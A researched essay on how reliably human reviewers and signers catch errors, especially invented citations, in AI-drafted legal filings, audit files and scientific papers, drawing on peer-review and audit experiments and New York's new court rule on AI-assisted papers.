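# How much human sign-off catches in AI-drafted high-stakes documents

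## What a signature certifies and how catching errors is measured

Sign-off is a named person's approval of a document after review, which makes that person answerable for it. Lawyers, auditors, doctors and ministers have long signed documents, but sign-off matters more now that large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to write fluent prose on request, draft court papers, audit files, medical notes and policy documents. Courts, audit firms, hospitals and governments allow such drafting on condition that a person reviews and signs the result. The models make mistakes that look like competent work. The best known is the invented citation, a reference to a case, study or other source that does not exist. The protection sign-off gives therefore depends on the share of a draft's errors that the signer finds.

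### What the signer promises

In New York civil litigation, a lawyer must sign every paper that goes to the court, and a party without a lawyer must sign their own. Under the New York State Unified Court System's *Part 130. Costs And Sanctions*, the signer certifies that the paper is not frivolous, and a paper that asserts false material facts counts as frivolous. The signer certifies this only to the best of their knowledge and belief after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". When deciding whether someone's conduct was frivolous, a judge must consider, among other things, how much time that person had to investigate. The judge can impose a sanction of up to $10,000 for a single occurrence, on top of the other side's costs.

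A company audit ends in a signed opinion. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets auditing standards for listed companies in the United States, prescribes its wording. In a clean opinion under the PCAOB's *AS 3101*, the auditor states that the accounts "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's position and results. The auditor also states that the audit aimed for reasonable assurance and that the team examined evidence "on a test basis", meaning a selection of it. Small errors can therefore remain in accounts that deserve a clean opinion. The firm signs the opinion and must also report to the PCAOB the name of the engagement partner, who is responsible for the audit. In 2024 the PCAOB clarified that this partner must exercise due professional care in supervising and reviewing the work.

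In British government policy, an impact assessment sets out the expected costs and benefits of a measure, and the responsible minister signs it. For example, in an assessment about the environmental assessment of infrastructure projects (UK Government, 2012), the minister, Bob Neill, declared that he had read it, that it gave "a fair and reasonable view" of the expected costs, benefits and impact, and that the benefits justified the costs.

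Each of these people certifies something less than an error-free document. The lawyer certifies an honest belief formed after some inquiry, the audit firm certifies an opinion based on a selection of evidence, and the minister certifies having read the document and found it reasonable.

### Rules for AI-assisted papers

New York now has a stricter model rule, which each court may choose to adopt. The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) added Part 161 to the court rules, in force since 1 June 2026. Part 161 allows lawyers and parties to use AI to prepare papers, and its policy is that they should not have to disclose this, because a signer's duties are the same whatever the tool. Where a court adopts the model rule, anyone who has used AI must "carefully review the paper and independently ensure" that it contains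 no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. By signing, that person certifies that they did the review and that the paper contains nothing fabricated.

Unlike the older promise, that last one is not qualified by "to the best of my knowledge". On a literal reading, a lawyer who checks conscientiously but misses one invented case has certified something untrue, although the judge keeps discretion over whether to punish it. Mondaq's *The More Things Change, the More They Stay the Same* describes a similar case, Ader, in which a lawyer conceded that he had used AI and said he had verified the results but must have missed some errors. It reports that the court system proposed Part 161 just weeks after that decision.

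The American Bar Association had taken a more graduated position in its Formal Opinion 512 of 2024. Under the opinion, a lawyer should reasonably understand what a tool can and cannot do, and should check its output as much as the tool and the task require. The lawyer can check less where earlier testing gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". This is sensible advice for a lawyer who knows how often the tool fails at the task and how easily a reader would notice the failures.

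Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, reviewed the rules, ethics opinions, bar reports and training materials on AI that guide New York's justice system, and found very little on how likely human review is to catch errors. Williams, who works at a New York appellate court and the University at Buffalo, uses an engineering scheme that splits risk into how often a failure occurs, how severe it is, and how likely someone is to catch it before it does harm. Researchers have measured how often particular legal tools failed at particular times, but they have not graded the severity of those failures or measured how likely a reader is to catch them. The rules nonetheless treat careful human review as sufficient protection, and the state bar association has acknowledged that independent studies and benchmarks are not available.

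Williams argues that institutions fill this gap with procedures such as written policies, training courses, small private trials, and a duty to review. Procedures appeal partly because they are easy to audit. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a federal case in Mississippi, a law firm had a written policy requiring independent verification of AI output, but one of its lawyers filed invented material anyway. Williams blames the policy because it required verification without specifying how much the tool and the task needed. The lawyer may instead have simply ignored the policy, in which case a more detailed one would not have helped.

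The finding comes from one state's documents and concerns only legal work. The people who wrote the rules had no figures on human review in their own field, but, as Williams acknowledges, researchers have spent decades measuring how people catch automation's mistakes in cockpits, control rooms and clinics.

The rules can reasonably be defended even without a high catch rate, because somebody has to answer for an error when it surfaces, and a court cannot sanction a language model. By Williams's own account, a lawyer who certifies a filing takes personal responsibility for it "whatever the tool produced", but does not assert that relying on the tool was wise. Someone who expects to answer for a document may also read it more carefully or decide not to file it.

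An older signing duty provides some evidence for that second effect. In 1983 the US federal courts strengthened Rule 11, under which a lawyer's signature vouches for the basis of a filing. The change was meant to make lawyers "stop and think" first. *Special issue on Rule 11* (1991), from the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' own research body, reports a survey of all US district judges in late 1990. Of the 455 who answered the relevant question, 41% thought the problem of groundless litigation had eased since the change, 43% saw no change and 8% thought it had got worse. Four in five judges thought the rule had done good overall.

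These are judges' impressions, with no comparison group, and a groundless lawsuit is not the same as an error in a document. The judges were also less enthusiastic about the rule than about other tools. Only 23% called Rule 11 sanctions very effective at controlling groundless litigation, compared with 51% for prompt rulings on motions to dismiss.

A signature requirement imposes accountability from outside, and experiments with automation suggest why that might do less than intended. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. They had airline pilots fly scenarios in which the automated systems sometimes misled them. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. The researchers found a difference only when they went back through the data and looked at pilots who reported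 an inner sense of accountability.

### Counting what a reader catches

The detection rate is the share of a document's errors that a reviewer reports or corrects. An escaped error is one that remains after the last review.

The number of errors a reader misses depends as much on the draft as on the reader. If a draft has *N* errors and the reader's detection rate is *d*, the reader misses *N* × (1 − *d*) errors on average. With 10 errors and a detection rate of 30%, that is 7 errors. If a better model produced only 2 errors in the same document, the same reader would miss 1.4 on average without being any more careful.

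Certifying that a paper contains nothing fabricated is a harder test than an average detection rate, because one missed fabrication makes the certificate false. Suppose all 10 errors are invented cases, and the reader has the same chance of catching each, independently of the others. If that chance is 30%, the chance of catching all ten is 0.3^10, or about 6 in a million. At 90%, it is still only about 35%, so a signer can catch most of the errors and still certify falsely. If the draft contains only one invented case, the chance of catching everything equals the detection rate. Real errors will not be so uniform, and a lawyer who routinely looks up every citation should catch nearly all the invented ones together.

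A reviewer can also raise the detection rate by marking everything, so the rate is incomplete without a count of false alarms, which are correct passages marked as wrong. If the reader who found 3 of the 10 errors had also marked 6 correct passages, two thirds of the marks would be mistaken, and the author would have to check all nine to find out which. Williams describes an extreme case from a 2026 test of AI systems, in which Liu, Stammbach and Henderson put errors into the citations of legal briefs. The system that found the largest share of the errors caught 83% of them, but it flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones.

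Some errors are also much harder to catch than others. An error of commission puts something false or invented in the text, such as a nonexistent case, a misquoted judgment or a wrong dose. An error of omission leaves out something the text should include, such as a binding precedent or an allergy relevant to the prescription.

A missing precedent is harder to catch than an invented case or a misquotation because nothing on the page points to it. A suspicious reader can look up an invented case by its name and number, and can compare a misquotation with its source. But a reader can verify every statement in a draft and still approve a document that leaves out the one case that decides the dispute. To notice the omission, the reader needs an idea of what the document should contain that does not come from the document. An experienced specialist may remember it, and a checklist can supply some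 of it. Otherwise somebody has to do the research again, which is the work the AI was supposed to save. Williams argues that reviewing the output cannot meet the duty here "even in principle". That is a little strong, given what specialists remember, but it holds for a reader who has only the draft.

One New York judge has said that a major problem with AI-generated filings is that they ignore controlling decisions of the state's appellate courts. The certificate in New York's model rule does not cover this problem. The signer certifies that the paper contains nothing fabricated, which can be true of a brief that omits the controlling case, though the lawyer may have breached other professional duties.

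### Planted errors and recorded failures

Calculating a detection rate requires knowing how many errors a draft contained, which nobody knows in ordinary work. A reviewer who returns a draft with three corrections may have found all three errors in it or three out of thirty. The share of AI drafts that reviewers accept unchanged is also ambiguous because, as Williams points out, a high figure may come from a reliable tool or a lenient reviewer.

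To know how many errors there are to catch, experimenters plant them in a document, then give it to reviewers and count how many they mark. Every reviewer sees the same text, and the experimenters can compare kinds of error, including omissions, which they create by deleting a necessary passage from a known place. But the setting is artificial. The experimenters choose how many errors to plant and how obvious to make them, and a document full of errors may make reviewers more alert than a single error in an otherwise sound draft would. Participants may try harder than usual because they are being watched, or less hard because mistakes won't harm a client or lead to a fine. The original document may also contain errors that nobody planted, and a reviewer who reports one could be scored as raising a false alarm.

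The other source is the record of failures: corrected policies, withdrawn reports, and court decisions about invented citations. These errors occurred in real work, with real deadlines, fees and penalties. But the record doesn't show the total number of errors, because it omits those the signer caught before the document left the office and those nobody has noticed. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) makes this point about court cases, where "we are only seeing the instances when someone got caught" and a court reported it. Even the reported cases are hard to count. In early June 2026, three trackers of American cases gave totals from 797 to 1,058.

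In the earlier example of a draft with 10 errors, the signer catches 3 and misses 7, and opposing counsel notices one of the 7. The record shows one failure. If another lawyer signs a draft with a single error, misses it, and the other side spots it, the record also shows one failure. The first signer's detection rate was 30% and the second's was zero, but their records are the same.

Relying on published opinions narrows the record further, because they leave out most Rule 11 disputes and give a poor idea of where those disputes arise. For its Rule 11 study, the Federal Judicial Center compared published opinions with court files in five federal districts. Only 66 published opinions from those districts dealt with Rule 11 from 1983 to 1989. The files covered a shorter period but held 980 cases in which someone had invoked the rule, and judges had ruled on 769 motions. Nationwide, two districts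 produced 38% of the published Rule 11 opinions.

AI errors may be recorded more completely than that, since database compilers now search for them and judges are alert to them. But these records cover invented and misrepresented authorities, which are errors of commission. If a filing omits a precedent and the other side doesn't remember it either, the omission goes unrecorded.

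## Journal reviewers tested with planted errors

Before publishing a paper, a scientific journal usually asks outside researchers to read it and advise the editor, a practice called peer review. Medical journals have several times planted errors in papers and counted how many their reviewers reported. Like a lawyer or auditor reviewing a document for signature, a peer reviewer has limited time to judge whether a finished text that somebody else drafted is sound. But the reviewer is not accountable for the paper as a lawyer or auditor is for a document they sign.

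### Two tests from 1998

Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, had accepted and added eight weaknesses to it. They sent it to 420 reviewers and got 221 reports back. On average, the reports commented on 2 of the 8 weaknesses.

The researchers mainly wanted to know whether reviews would improve if reviewers could not see who had written the paper, or if they had to sign their reports. They divided the reviewers at random into five groups. Two groups got the paper without the authors' names and two got it with the names, and one group in each pair had to sign. The fifth group got the paper in the journal's usual way, with names visible and no signature required, and did not know about the experiment. The two signing groups commented on 1.7 and 1.8 weaknesses on average, and the others on 2.1 and 1.9. None of these differences was statistically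 significant. With around 44 reports per group, the trial could have missed a small benefit from signing, but the signers' averages were, if anything, lower.

Hiding the authors' names seemed to make reviewers less likely to recommend rejection. The odds were about half as high, though the result was only borderline significant. Reviewers who could not see the names noticed about as many weaknesses as the rest.

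In the same year, Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues published *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, a test of reviewers at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. They wrote a fictitious paper on a migraine drug trial and planted 10 major and 13 minor errors in it. The 203 reviewers who returned a review found about 34% of the major errors. Two thirds of these reviewers did not notice that the paper's results did not support its conclusions.

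### The BMJ training trial

A larger experiment followed at the *BMJ*. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three published papers and disguised the papers' origin. Each paper described a randomised trial of a way of organising clinical work. The researchers randomly assigned 607 of the journal's reviewers to a day's workshop, a self-taught training package or no training. Everyone reviewed the first paper before any training, the second paper two to three months after training and the third about six months later. The reviewers knew the papers were part of a study, had three weeks for each and worked unpaid.

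In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), reviewers from all groups combined found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper (29%), 2.71 in the second (30%) and 3.0 in the third (33%).

Reviewers varied widely in how many errors they found. *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article on peer review, reports that each paper had between 418 and 522 reviewers and that the standard deviation for the first paper was 1.9 errors. A reviewer one standard deviation above the average therefore found about half of the nine errors, and a reviewer one standard deviation below it found fewer than one.

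In all three papers, reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, meaning that something other than chance could influence which participants got which treatment. Anyone trained to appraise trials knows to look for this flaw. Reviewers were particularly poor at noticing errors about the study's context. This fits their difficulty with omissions, since a reader presumably needs knowledge from outside the paper to see that its context is wrong.

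Training helped a little, as the results for the second and third papers show.

| | No training | Self-taught package | Workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors found, second paper | 2.13 (24%) | 3.14 (35%) | 2.96 (33%) |
| Major errors found, third paper | 2.71 (30%) | 3.37 (37%) | 3.18 (35%) |
| Recommended rejecting the second paper | 76% | 92% | 84% |

On the second paper, the trained groups found about one more error out of nine than the untrained group. By the third paper the gap was about half an error, and it was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for how well each reviewer had done at the start. Schroter and colleagues conclude that the benefit was no longer apparent, though it may only have become too small for the trial to detect reliably. Even on the second paper, trained reviewers missed almost two thirds of the major errors. The later averages also slightly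 overstate how well reviewers did, because those who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors in it (2.11, against 2.67 for those who stayed).

The 2016 meta-analysis *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials with 616 reviewers, including the *BMJ* trial, and found that training, mentoring and feedback had no overall effect on the quality of reports. The trials had inconsistent results and lost many participants, so a modest effect remains possible.

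### Reviewers who stop at a fatal flaw

All these rates count only the errors reviewers wrote down, and reviewers may have noticed more. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, was unknowingly a reviewer in a *BMJ* experiment with eight planted errors, apparently the one by Godlee and colleagues. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, she recalled telling the editors that the paper was unpublishable and had a number of fatal flaws. She listed three and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller list, but they never asked. She believes many reviewers would have done the same, and objects that the journal treated reviewing as spotting errors, when she considers it mostly a matter of judgment.

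By her account, she gave the right verdict and scored 3 out of 8. Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that some of their reviewers may also have stopped looking for errors once they had found enough to recommend rejection. For the first paper, 70% of the reviewers who stayed in the trial recommended rejection, as did 58% of those who later dropped out.

In both the *BMJ* trial and the one by Baxt and colleagues, reviewers who recommended rejection found more errors than those who did not. In the latter, the 117 reviewers who recommended rejection listed 39% of the major errors, the 67 who asked for a revision listed 30%, and the 15 who would have accepted the paper listed 17%. If stopping early were the main reason for the low rates, the reviewers who did not recommend rejection should have found more, since they had no reason to stop.

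Greenhalgh could still be right, because reviewers who notice more errors are more likely to reject a paper, and those who rejected this one could have noticed more than they listed. Suppose every rejecting reviewer had noticed 78% of the major errors, twice as many as they listed, and the other reviewers had listed everything they saw. The average for all reviewers would then rise from 34% to roughly 57%. If only half of the rejecting reviewers had left errors off their lists, it would rise to about 46%.

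Both assumptions are guesses, and 57% looks too high. The average reviewer in the *BMJ* trial reported spending nearly two hours on a paper, which is a long time for someone who stops after writing a quick paragraph. But unlike Greenhalgh, those reviewers knew they were in a study, so they may have been less inclined to stop.

The reviewers who did not reject the *BMJ* papers provide a cleaner test, because they can't have stopped looking for flaws after deciding to reject. For each of the three papers, fewer than 40% of them reported the biased randomisation. Since at least 30% of reviewers did not reject the first paper, at least 18% of all its reviewers neither rejected it nor mentioned its most commonly noticed major flaw, though some may have seen the flaw and thought it unimportant.

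### Errors in papers that passed review

Reviewers also miss many problems in real manuscripts. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. A reporting deficiency is typically an omission, such as not explaining how the researchers assigned patients to treatments. The detection rate is somewhat lower than the rates for planted errors, perhaps because omissions are harder to see.

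In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used a checker built from GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, to look for errors in 2,500 published AI papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and the journal TMLR. The checker looked only for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and results that contradict the text. It flagged an average of 4.66 per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of papers. More than half of these were mathematical. One paper reported that a dataset had 30 million pairs of examples when it had about 0.3 million.

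The researchers checked 316 flagged mistakes by hand and confirmed 263, or 83%. They also planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. If both rates held across the whole sample, the average paper would contain about 6.5 objective mistakes (4.66 × 0.83 ÷ 0.60). This estimate is loose because the planted errors came from only five papers and may have been easier or harder to find than natural ones.

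Most of the mistakes were minor. The checker flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake, meaning one that could change a result or mislead a typical reader, in 31% of the NeurIPS papers, 24% of the ICLR papers and 36% of the TMLR papers. NeurIPS papers averaged 3.8 mistakes in 2021 and 5.9 in 2025. The increase remained when the researchers checked only the first ten pages, so longer appendices cannot fully explain it.

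These counts include only errors that reached publication, so they do not give the reviewers' detection rate. Authors also revise their papers after acceptance and can add new mistakes that no reviewer sees.

Invented citations are easier to count, since a reference either exists or does not. GPTZero, which sells AI-text detection software, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), an analysis of the results, counts 100 invented citations in 53 papers, about 1% of those scanned. Three to five reviewers had read each paper. Authors may have added some of the citations in the final revision, after reviewers had read the papers, but Fortune (2026) reports that GPTZero also found 50 in papers still under review for ICLR 2026, and that ICLR then hired the company to check submissions.

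The rate was higher at conferences on language processing. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, searched all 17,842 papers from six conferences held in 2024 and 2025 and found at least one invented citation in 295 of them. The share rose from 0.28% of papers in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025, and reached 3.7% (154 of 4,167) at EMNLP 2025, the latest of the six. These are minimum figures, because the search covered only references that mentioned certain conferences or arXiv, where researchers post papers before publication. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports 3 confirmed invented references in the 2025 proceedings of the SIGCSE Technical Symposium and 17, across seven publications, in the 2026 proceedings.

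In medicine, a team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University audited 2.5 million open-access papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. The audit found 4,046 invented citations in 2,810 papers, or about one paper in 890, according to the University of Eastern Finland, which took part. One paper had 18 invented references out of 30. The rate rose from one paper in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

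These medical figures are probably far too low. According to Practical Neurology, the audit left out references without an identifier from the PubMed database, which many invented references presumably lack, and the team did not estimate how many cases it missed. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, used a different method on a sample from the same archive. They measured how much the share of references with untraceable titles had risen since before language models were widely used. They estimate 8,140 invented citations for August 2025 alone, twice what Topaz's team found in three years. They regard the method as conservative, but it measures only a statistical excess, so it cannot show that any particular reference is invented.

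Zhao and colleagues also come closest to measuring a detection rate in real work. They compared 2,241 biology preprints that had untraceable references with the versions journals later published, and estimate that 85.3% of the invented citations remained after authors, reviewers and editors had worked on the papers. Journals may catch a larger share than this suggests, because the comparison leaves out papers they rejected, some perhaps for their references. But authors may have corrected some citations on their own, in which case reviewers caught even fewer. More prestigious journals did little better, except at the very top.

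One reason reviewers miss these citations is that they rarely look them up. The median paper in the language-processing study had 39 references. Checking them all at two minutes each would take 78 minutes, most of the time an average reviewer in the *BMJ* trial spent on the whole paper. Invented references also tend to appear among genuine ones. About two thirds of the affected papers had only one or two suspicious references, and Sakai and colleagues think only a reader who knows the cited field well is likely to notice them.

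### From reviewer to signer

A lawyer who signs a brief has more at stake than a reviewer who signs a report, because the reviewer is only giving advice and nobody fines the reviewer if the paper turns out to be wrong. The experiment by Godlee and colleagues therefore doesn't show whether legal liability makes people read more carefully. It does suggest that signing one's name has little effect by itself, much as making pilots accountable for their performance had little effect in the work of Mosier and colleagues.

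Signers also often have better material to check against. A reviewer normally sees the paper and cannot inspect what happened in the trial, whereas a lawyer has the client's file and a doctor can ask the patient. The reviewers were probably at no great disadvantage in expertise. Schroter and colleagues chose topics that apply across health care so that few reviewers would lack the relevant knowledge, and the planted errors concerned methods that reviewers of clinical trials should know. How the time compares depends on the document, since two hours is generous for a short letter but very little for a long brief with dozens of authorities.

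The high rejection rates in the *BMJ* trial offer limited reassurance that a signer would send back a flawed draft, because each paper had nine major errors and a reviewer needed to notice only one or two to reject it. If each error had an independent 29% chance of being noticed, a reviewer would notice at least one of the nine about 95% of the time, but would notice the error in a draft with only one 29% of the time. The 95% is too optimistic because real errors vary in difficulty and real reviewers in skill, but a better draft still gives its reader fewer chances to become suspicious. A signer who plans to correct and use a draft also has to find all the errors, and so can't stop, as a reviewer might, after finding enough to reject it.

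The planted errors were mostly flaws in method, which a reader has to think about the study to recognise. The detection rates of 25% to 34% are a reasonable starting point for estimating how often signers catch similar errors, such as a weak legal argument or an unjustified assumption in a policy's cost estimate. They are a poor guide to how often signers catch invented citations, which can be found by looking up every reference. New York's model rule requires signers to ensure that nothing is fabricated, while journals have generally left authors to check their own reference lists.

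Looking up a citation may not expose a fake if the signer stops at the search result. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a nonexistent paper, supposedly from a 2024 conference, and at least one published paper had cited it. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries. The safe check is to open the source itself, which also lets the signer see whether it supports the claim.

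A signer's interest in the result may also affect how many errors they catch. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises an experiment in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals read one of two versions of a trial report, which differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference between treatments. Reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version and gave the positive version higher marks for its methods, though these were identical. A lawyer reading a draft that argues a client's case has a personal stake that these reviewers lacked, and may be even less inclined to question a helpful precedent.

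## Auditors reviewing workpapers and company accounts

An audit file consists of workpapers, the documents in which auditors record what they tested, how they tested it and what they concluded. Junior staff prepare most of them. A senior, usually a few years into the job, reviews the staff's work, a manager reviews it again, and the engagement partner supervises the whole audit before the firm signs its opinion.

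Managers spend more than half their working hours reviewing work, according to Bamber and Ramsay (2001), in *Workpaper Reviews*, but *Coaching Today's Auditors*, a later experiment, puts the share for audit supervisors at up to 30%.

If an AI system drafts the workpapers, it does the junior's job and the reviewers above still do theirs. Audit firms have long reviewed drafts written by people in the way that courts and hospitals now review drafts written by AI. Audit reviewers also resemble signers more closely than journal reviewers do, because reviewing is part of their job and they have to get the file ready for the firm to sign.

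### How much reviewers find

Audit researchers sort planted errors into two types. A mechanical error is a wrong calculation or a miscopied figure, and a reviewer can usually find the right figure elsewhere in the file. A conceptual error is a wrong procedure or a misinterpreted result, and a reviewer needs judgment to notice it. For example, an auditor might close a test when its result called for more work.

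Reviewers in these experiments rarely find more than half of the planted errors, according to the summary of earlier research by Gold, Gronewold and Salterio (2010) in *The Impact of Error-Management Climate, Error Type and Error Originator*. They add that most of this research used highly simplified exercises. They also note that detection fell below 50% in a somewhat more realistic experiment, reported in *Error Detection by Industry-Specialized Teams during Sequential Audit Review* (Owhoso, Messier and Lynch, 2002).

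Gold and colleagues also report a much higher figure from the same experiment, with reviewers who specialised in an industry catching 75% of the errors common in it. The two figures can both be right, because the 75% is closer to a best case than a typical rate. It covers only familiar errors, reviewed by the people best placed to see them. Owhoso and colleagues found that auditors working outside their own industries were not effective at detecting errors. A lawyer who signs an AI-drafted brief in an unfamiliar field may have the same difficulty.

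Even a rate somewhat below 50% would be better than that of the journal reviewers, who found 25% to 34% of the errors in most of the tests. The gap probably exists partly because a workpaper covers a limited task and comes with supporting evidence.

### Who finds which errors

In *Hierarchical Differences in Audit Workpaper Review Performance*, Harding and Trotman (1999) asked staff auditors and seniors to review a hypothetical set of workpapers. The seniors identified conceptual errors more accurately, while the staff auditors did better with mechanical ones. Ramsay (1994) had found the same difference between seniors, who were better at mechanical errors, and managers, who were better at conceptual ones. Auditors' attention seems to shift from the figures to the reasoning as they become more senior.

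These experiments did not include partners. If the pattern extends to them, the person who gives final approval is good at questioning the approach but relatively poor at noticing a miscopied number. This matters for AI drafts because an invented citation or a wrong figure is closer to a mechanical error, and finding one depends more on patience and a source to check against than on experience.

Junior auditors' advantage may come partly from practice. In Carrasco (2016), *The Effect of Off-Site Audit Work on the Judgment Quality*, accounting students acted as staff auditors. Those who had prepared an audit test before reviewing a similar one found more mechanical errors than those who had only reviewed. Carrasco was concerned that new auditors no longer learn by doing basic tasks, because audit firms send those tasks to remote service centres. New auditors would lose the same practice if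 an AI system prepared the workpapers.

The students also found more errors when a high-ranking auditor was in the room, especially if they had prepared similar work first. The auditor's presence puts more immediate pressure on a reviewer than a signature does, which may explain why Carrasco found an effect when Mosier and colleagues found none from making pilots accountable, although students may react unusually strongly to a senior auditor.

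Pairs of reviewers from different ranks do well because each rank notices different things. Harding and Trotman combined the results of individual reviewers and found that a staff auditor and a senior together outperformed two seniors or two staff auditors. Bamber and Ramsay tested 35 managers and 39 seniors in *An Investigation of the Effects of Specialization in Audit Workpaper Review* (1997) and also found that the two ranks combined caught more than either did separately.

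Pooling the results of separate reviews can overstate what a team would catch, however. Owhoso and colleagues compared real teams of a senior and a manager with nominal teams, which pooled the findings of a senior and a manager who had worked individually. When the auditors worked in their own industry, the nominal teams found more mechanical errors than the real teams, but not more conceptual errors. Outside their industry, the real teams did worse on both. One plausible reason is that managers don't recheck the arithmetic when they know a senior has already reviewed the file. A second reviewer who relies on the first in this way catches fewer additional errors than one would expect from their individual detection rate.

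### Why limiting the review did not help

Bamber and Ramsay had half of their 74 auditors review for one type of error and the other half review for everything. The specialised reviewers were significantly less accurate and took longer on average, so dividing the work didn't save time either. The professional literature of the 1990s had recommended having seniors look only for mechanical errors and managers only for conceptual ones, which seems sensible if each group is better at finding its own type.

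The experiment does not establish why. The two types of error may be hard to separate in practice. A strange figure may be a copying mistake or the first sign of a wrong procedure, and a reviewer has to follow it up to find out which. Someone looking for only one type would then have to read nearly everything anyway and also decide which problems to pursue. The specialists may also have been unused to working this way, since surveys at the time suggested that most reviewers looked for everything. With practice, they might have caught up.

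Even if specialists do no worse at finding their own type of error, dividing the work between two reviewers also means that each error has only one chance of being noticed, instead of the two it would have with two full reviews.

This is a reason to be cautious about splitting the review of an AI draft, such as by having one person read for facts and another for argument. It gives little reason to avoid a separate citation check, because looking up every reference is a fixed procedure that ends when the list ends, whereas Bamber and Ramsay's specialists still had to search the file for whatever errors it might contain.

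Extra effort does not always help either. In Asare and McDaniel's *The effects of familiarity with the preparer and task complexity* (1996), reviewers redid more of the work when they did not know the preparer, but they caught no more of the wrong decisions about individual items in a sample. The study distinguished these errors from wrong conclusions about the whole population of items.

How a reviewer engages with the work may matter more. In *Coaching Today's Auditors*, 132 practising audit seniors reviewed a junior's search for liabilities missing from a company's accounts. Seniors who tried to teach the junior by asking probing questions found more of the planted errors than those who mostly asked for corrections. They also spent longer on the review, and more capable or conscientious reviewers may both coach more and find more errors, so the result does not prove that coaching improves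 detection. Still, a reviewer who has to explain a mistake must work out how it arose. With an AI draft, there is no junior to teach. The seniors coached less when they did not expect to work with the preparer again the next year, which suggests that reviewers of AI drafts may not bother to explain mistakes.

### Overconfidence and silence

A well-calibrated reviewer is right about 80% of the time when they feel 80% sure. *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process* (Harding, Hughes and Trotman, 2005) found that audit reviewers were overconfident in their judgments about errors in workpapers, with no difference between staff and seniors or between mechanical and conceptual errors.

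This makes a reviewer's sense of having done enough a poor guide to when to stop. It also weakens the common safeguard of having junior reviewers approve the easy parts and pass the doubtful ones upwards, because overconfident reviewers pass on too few. A lawyer or doctor who honestly reports having checked a draft carefully may be overconfident in the same way.

Some errors go uncorrected even after someone notices them. Gold and colleagues presented more than 190 auditors with an error that someone had discovered after the detailed review but before the client published its accounts. The error strongly suggested that the accounts were materially wrong. The researchers varied the type of error, who had made it, and whether the auditor's office had an open climate, in which people discuss mistakes and learn from them, or a blame climate, in which they expect sanctions for making or admitting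 one.

Auditors were more willing overall to report their own mechanical errors than a colleague's. An open office climate made them more willing to report a colleague's mechanical errors, to about the same level as their own, but did not affect their willingness to report their own. Neither effect appeared for other types of error.

Auditors have reasons to keep quiet. Reopening a finished file can put the audit over its time budget and hurt the auditor's appraisal, and it exposes the supervisors who approved the file to criticism. Gold and colleagues measured what auditors were willing to do in a hypothetical situation. Silence may well be more common in practice, since nobody in the experiment had to face an annoyed manager.

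Penalties for signers may therefore make a lawyer read a draft more carefully, but they may also discourage a junior colleague from mentioning an invented case they spot after filing. The opposing side or the judge then has to find it.

### Errors in signed audit reports

The experiments show what reviewers catch in exercises. Beyer, Draeger and Rapley (2020), in *Audit Engagement Review*, examined audit reports from real audits. An audit report is the short document that carries the firm's opinion and signature, and several people review it, from staff auditors up to the partner. Partners and managers told the researchers they review it at least as carefully as the rest of the audit.

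Of 1,875 audit reports, 8.2% contained an error. Major errors appeared in 5.6% of the reports, usually because the report lacked wording or content that the PCAOB requires. One report lacked the audit firm's signature, and another got the PCAOB's name wrong. Minor errors, such as "interal" for "internal", appeared in 2.9%, and some reports had both kinds. The researchers found minor errors mainly by running Microsoft Word's spelling and grammar check, so ordinary office software could have caught some of the errors that several layers of reviewers missed.

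The PCAOB had just changed the required format, which probably raised the number of errors because firms could no longer copy the previous year's report. As with AI drafts, reviewers had to read text that was new to them, so the sample is a fair comparison in that respect.

Errors were more common when the auditors finished close to the filing deadline. On average they finished about ten days before it. Finishing one standard deviation later raised the likelihood of an error by about 15%, which would take the rate from 8.2% to a little over 9%. This effect is modest, and time pressure accounts for only a small part of the errors. The researchers found no link with the busy season, but about 90% of the audits fell within it, which left few others for comparison.

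Spelling mistakes in an audit report don't harm investors, but they may be a sign of a careless audit. Beyer and colleagues checked whether companies later disclosed misstatements in the same accounts. Where the audit report contained an error, the odds of a later out-of-period adjustment were about three times as high. In these adjustments, a company quietly corrects the mistake in a later year's figures. They found no such link with the more serious restatements, in which companies reissue their past accounts. But only 1.2% of the sample, about 23 cases, had a restatement of this kind. By chance alone, about two of those would have coincided with an error in the audit report, so the test could easily have missed a real link.

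Like other records of failures, these figures give no detection rate, because nobody knows how many errors the drafts contained.

### What inspectors find

The PCAOB inspects a selection of audits each year, after the partner has approved the work and the firm has signed its opinion. Its most serious published finding, a Part I.A deficiency, means that the firm issued its opinion without enough appropriate evidence. In most cases, the team did not do some necessary work and its reviewers did not require it.

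*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency at the six largest firms.

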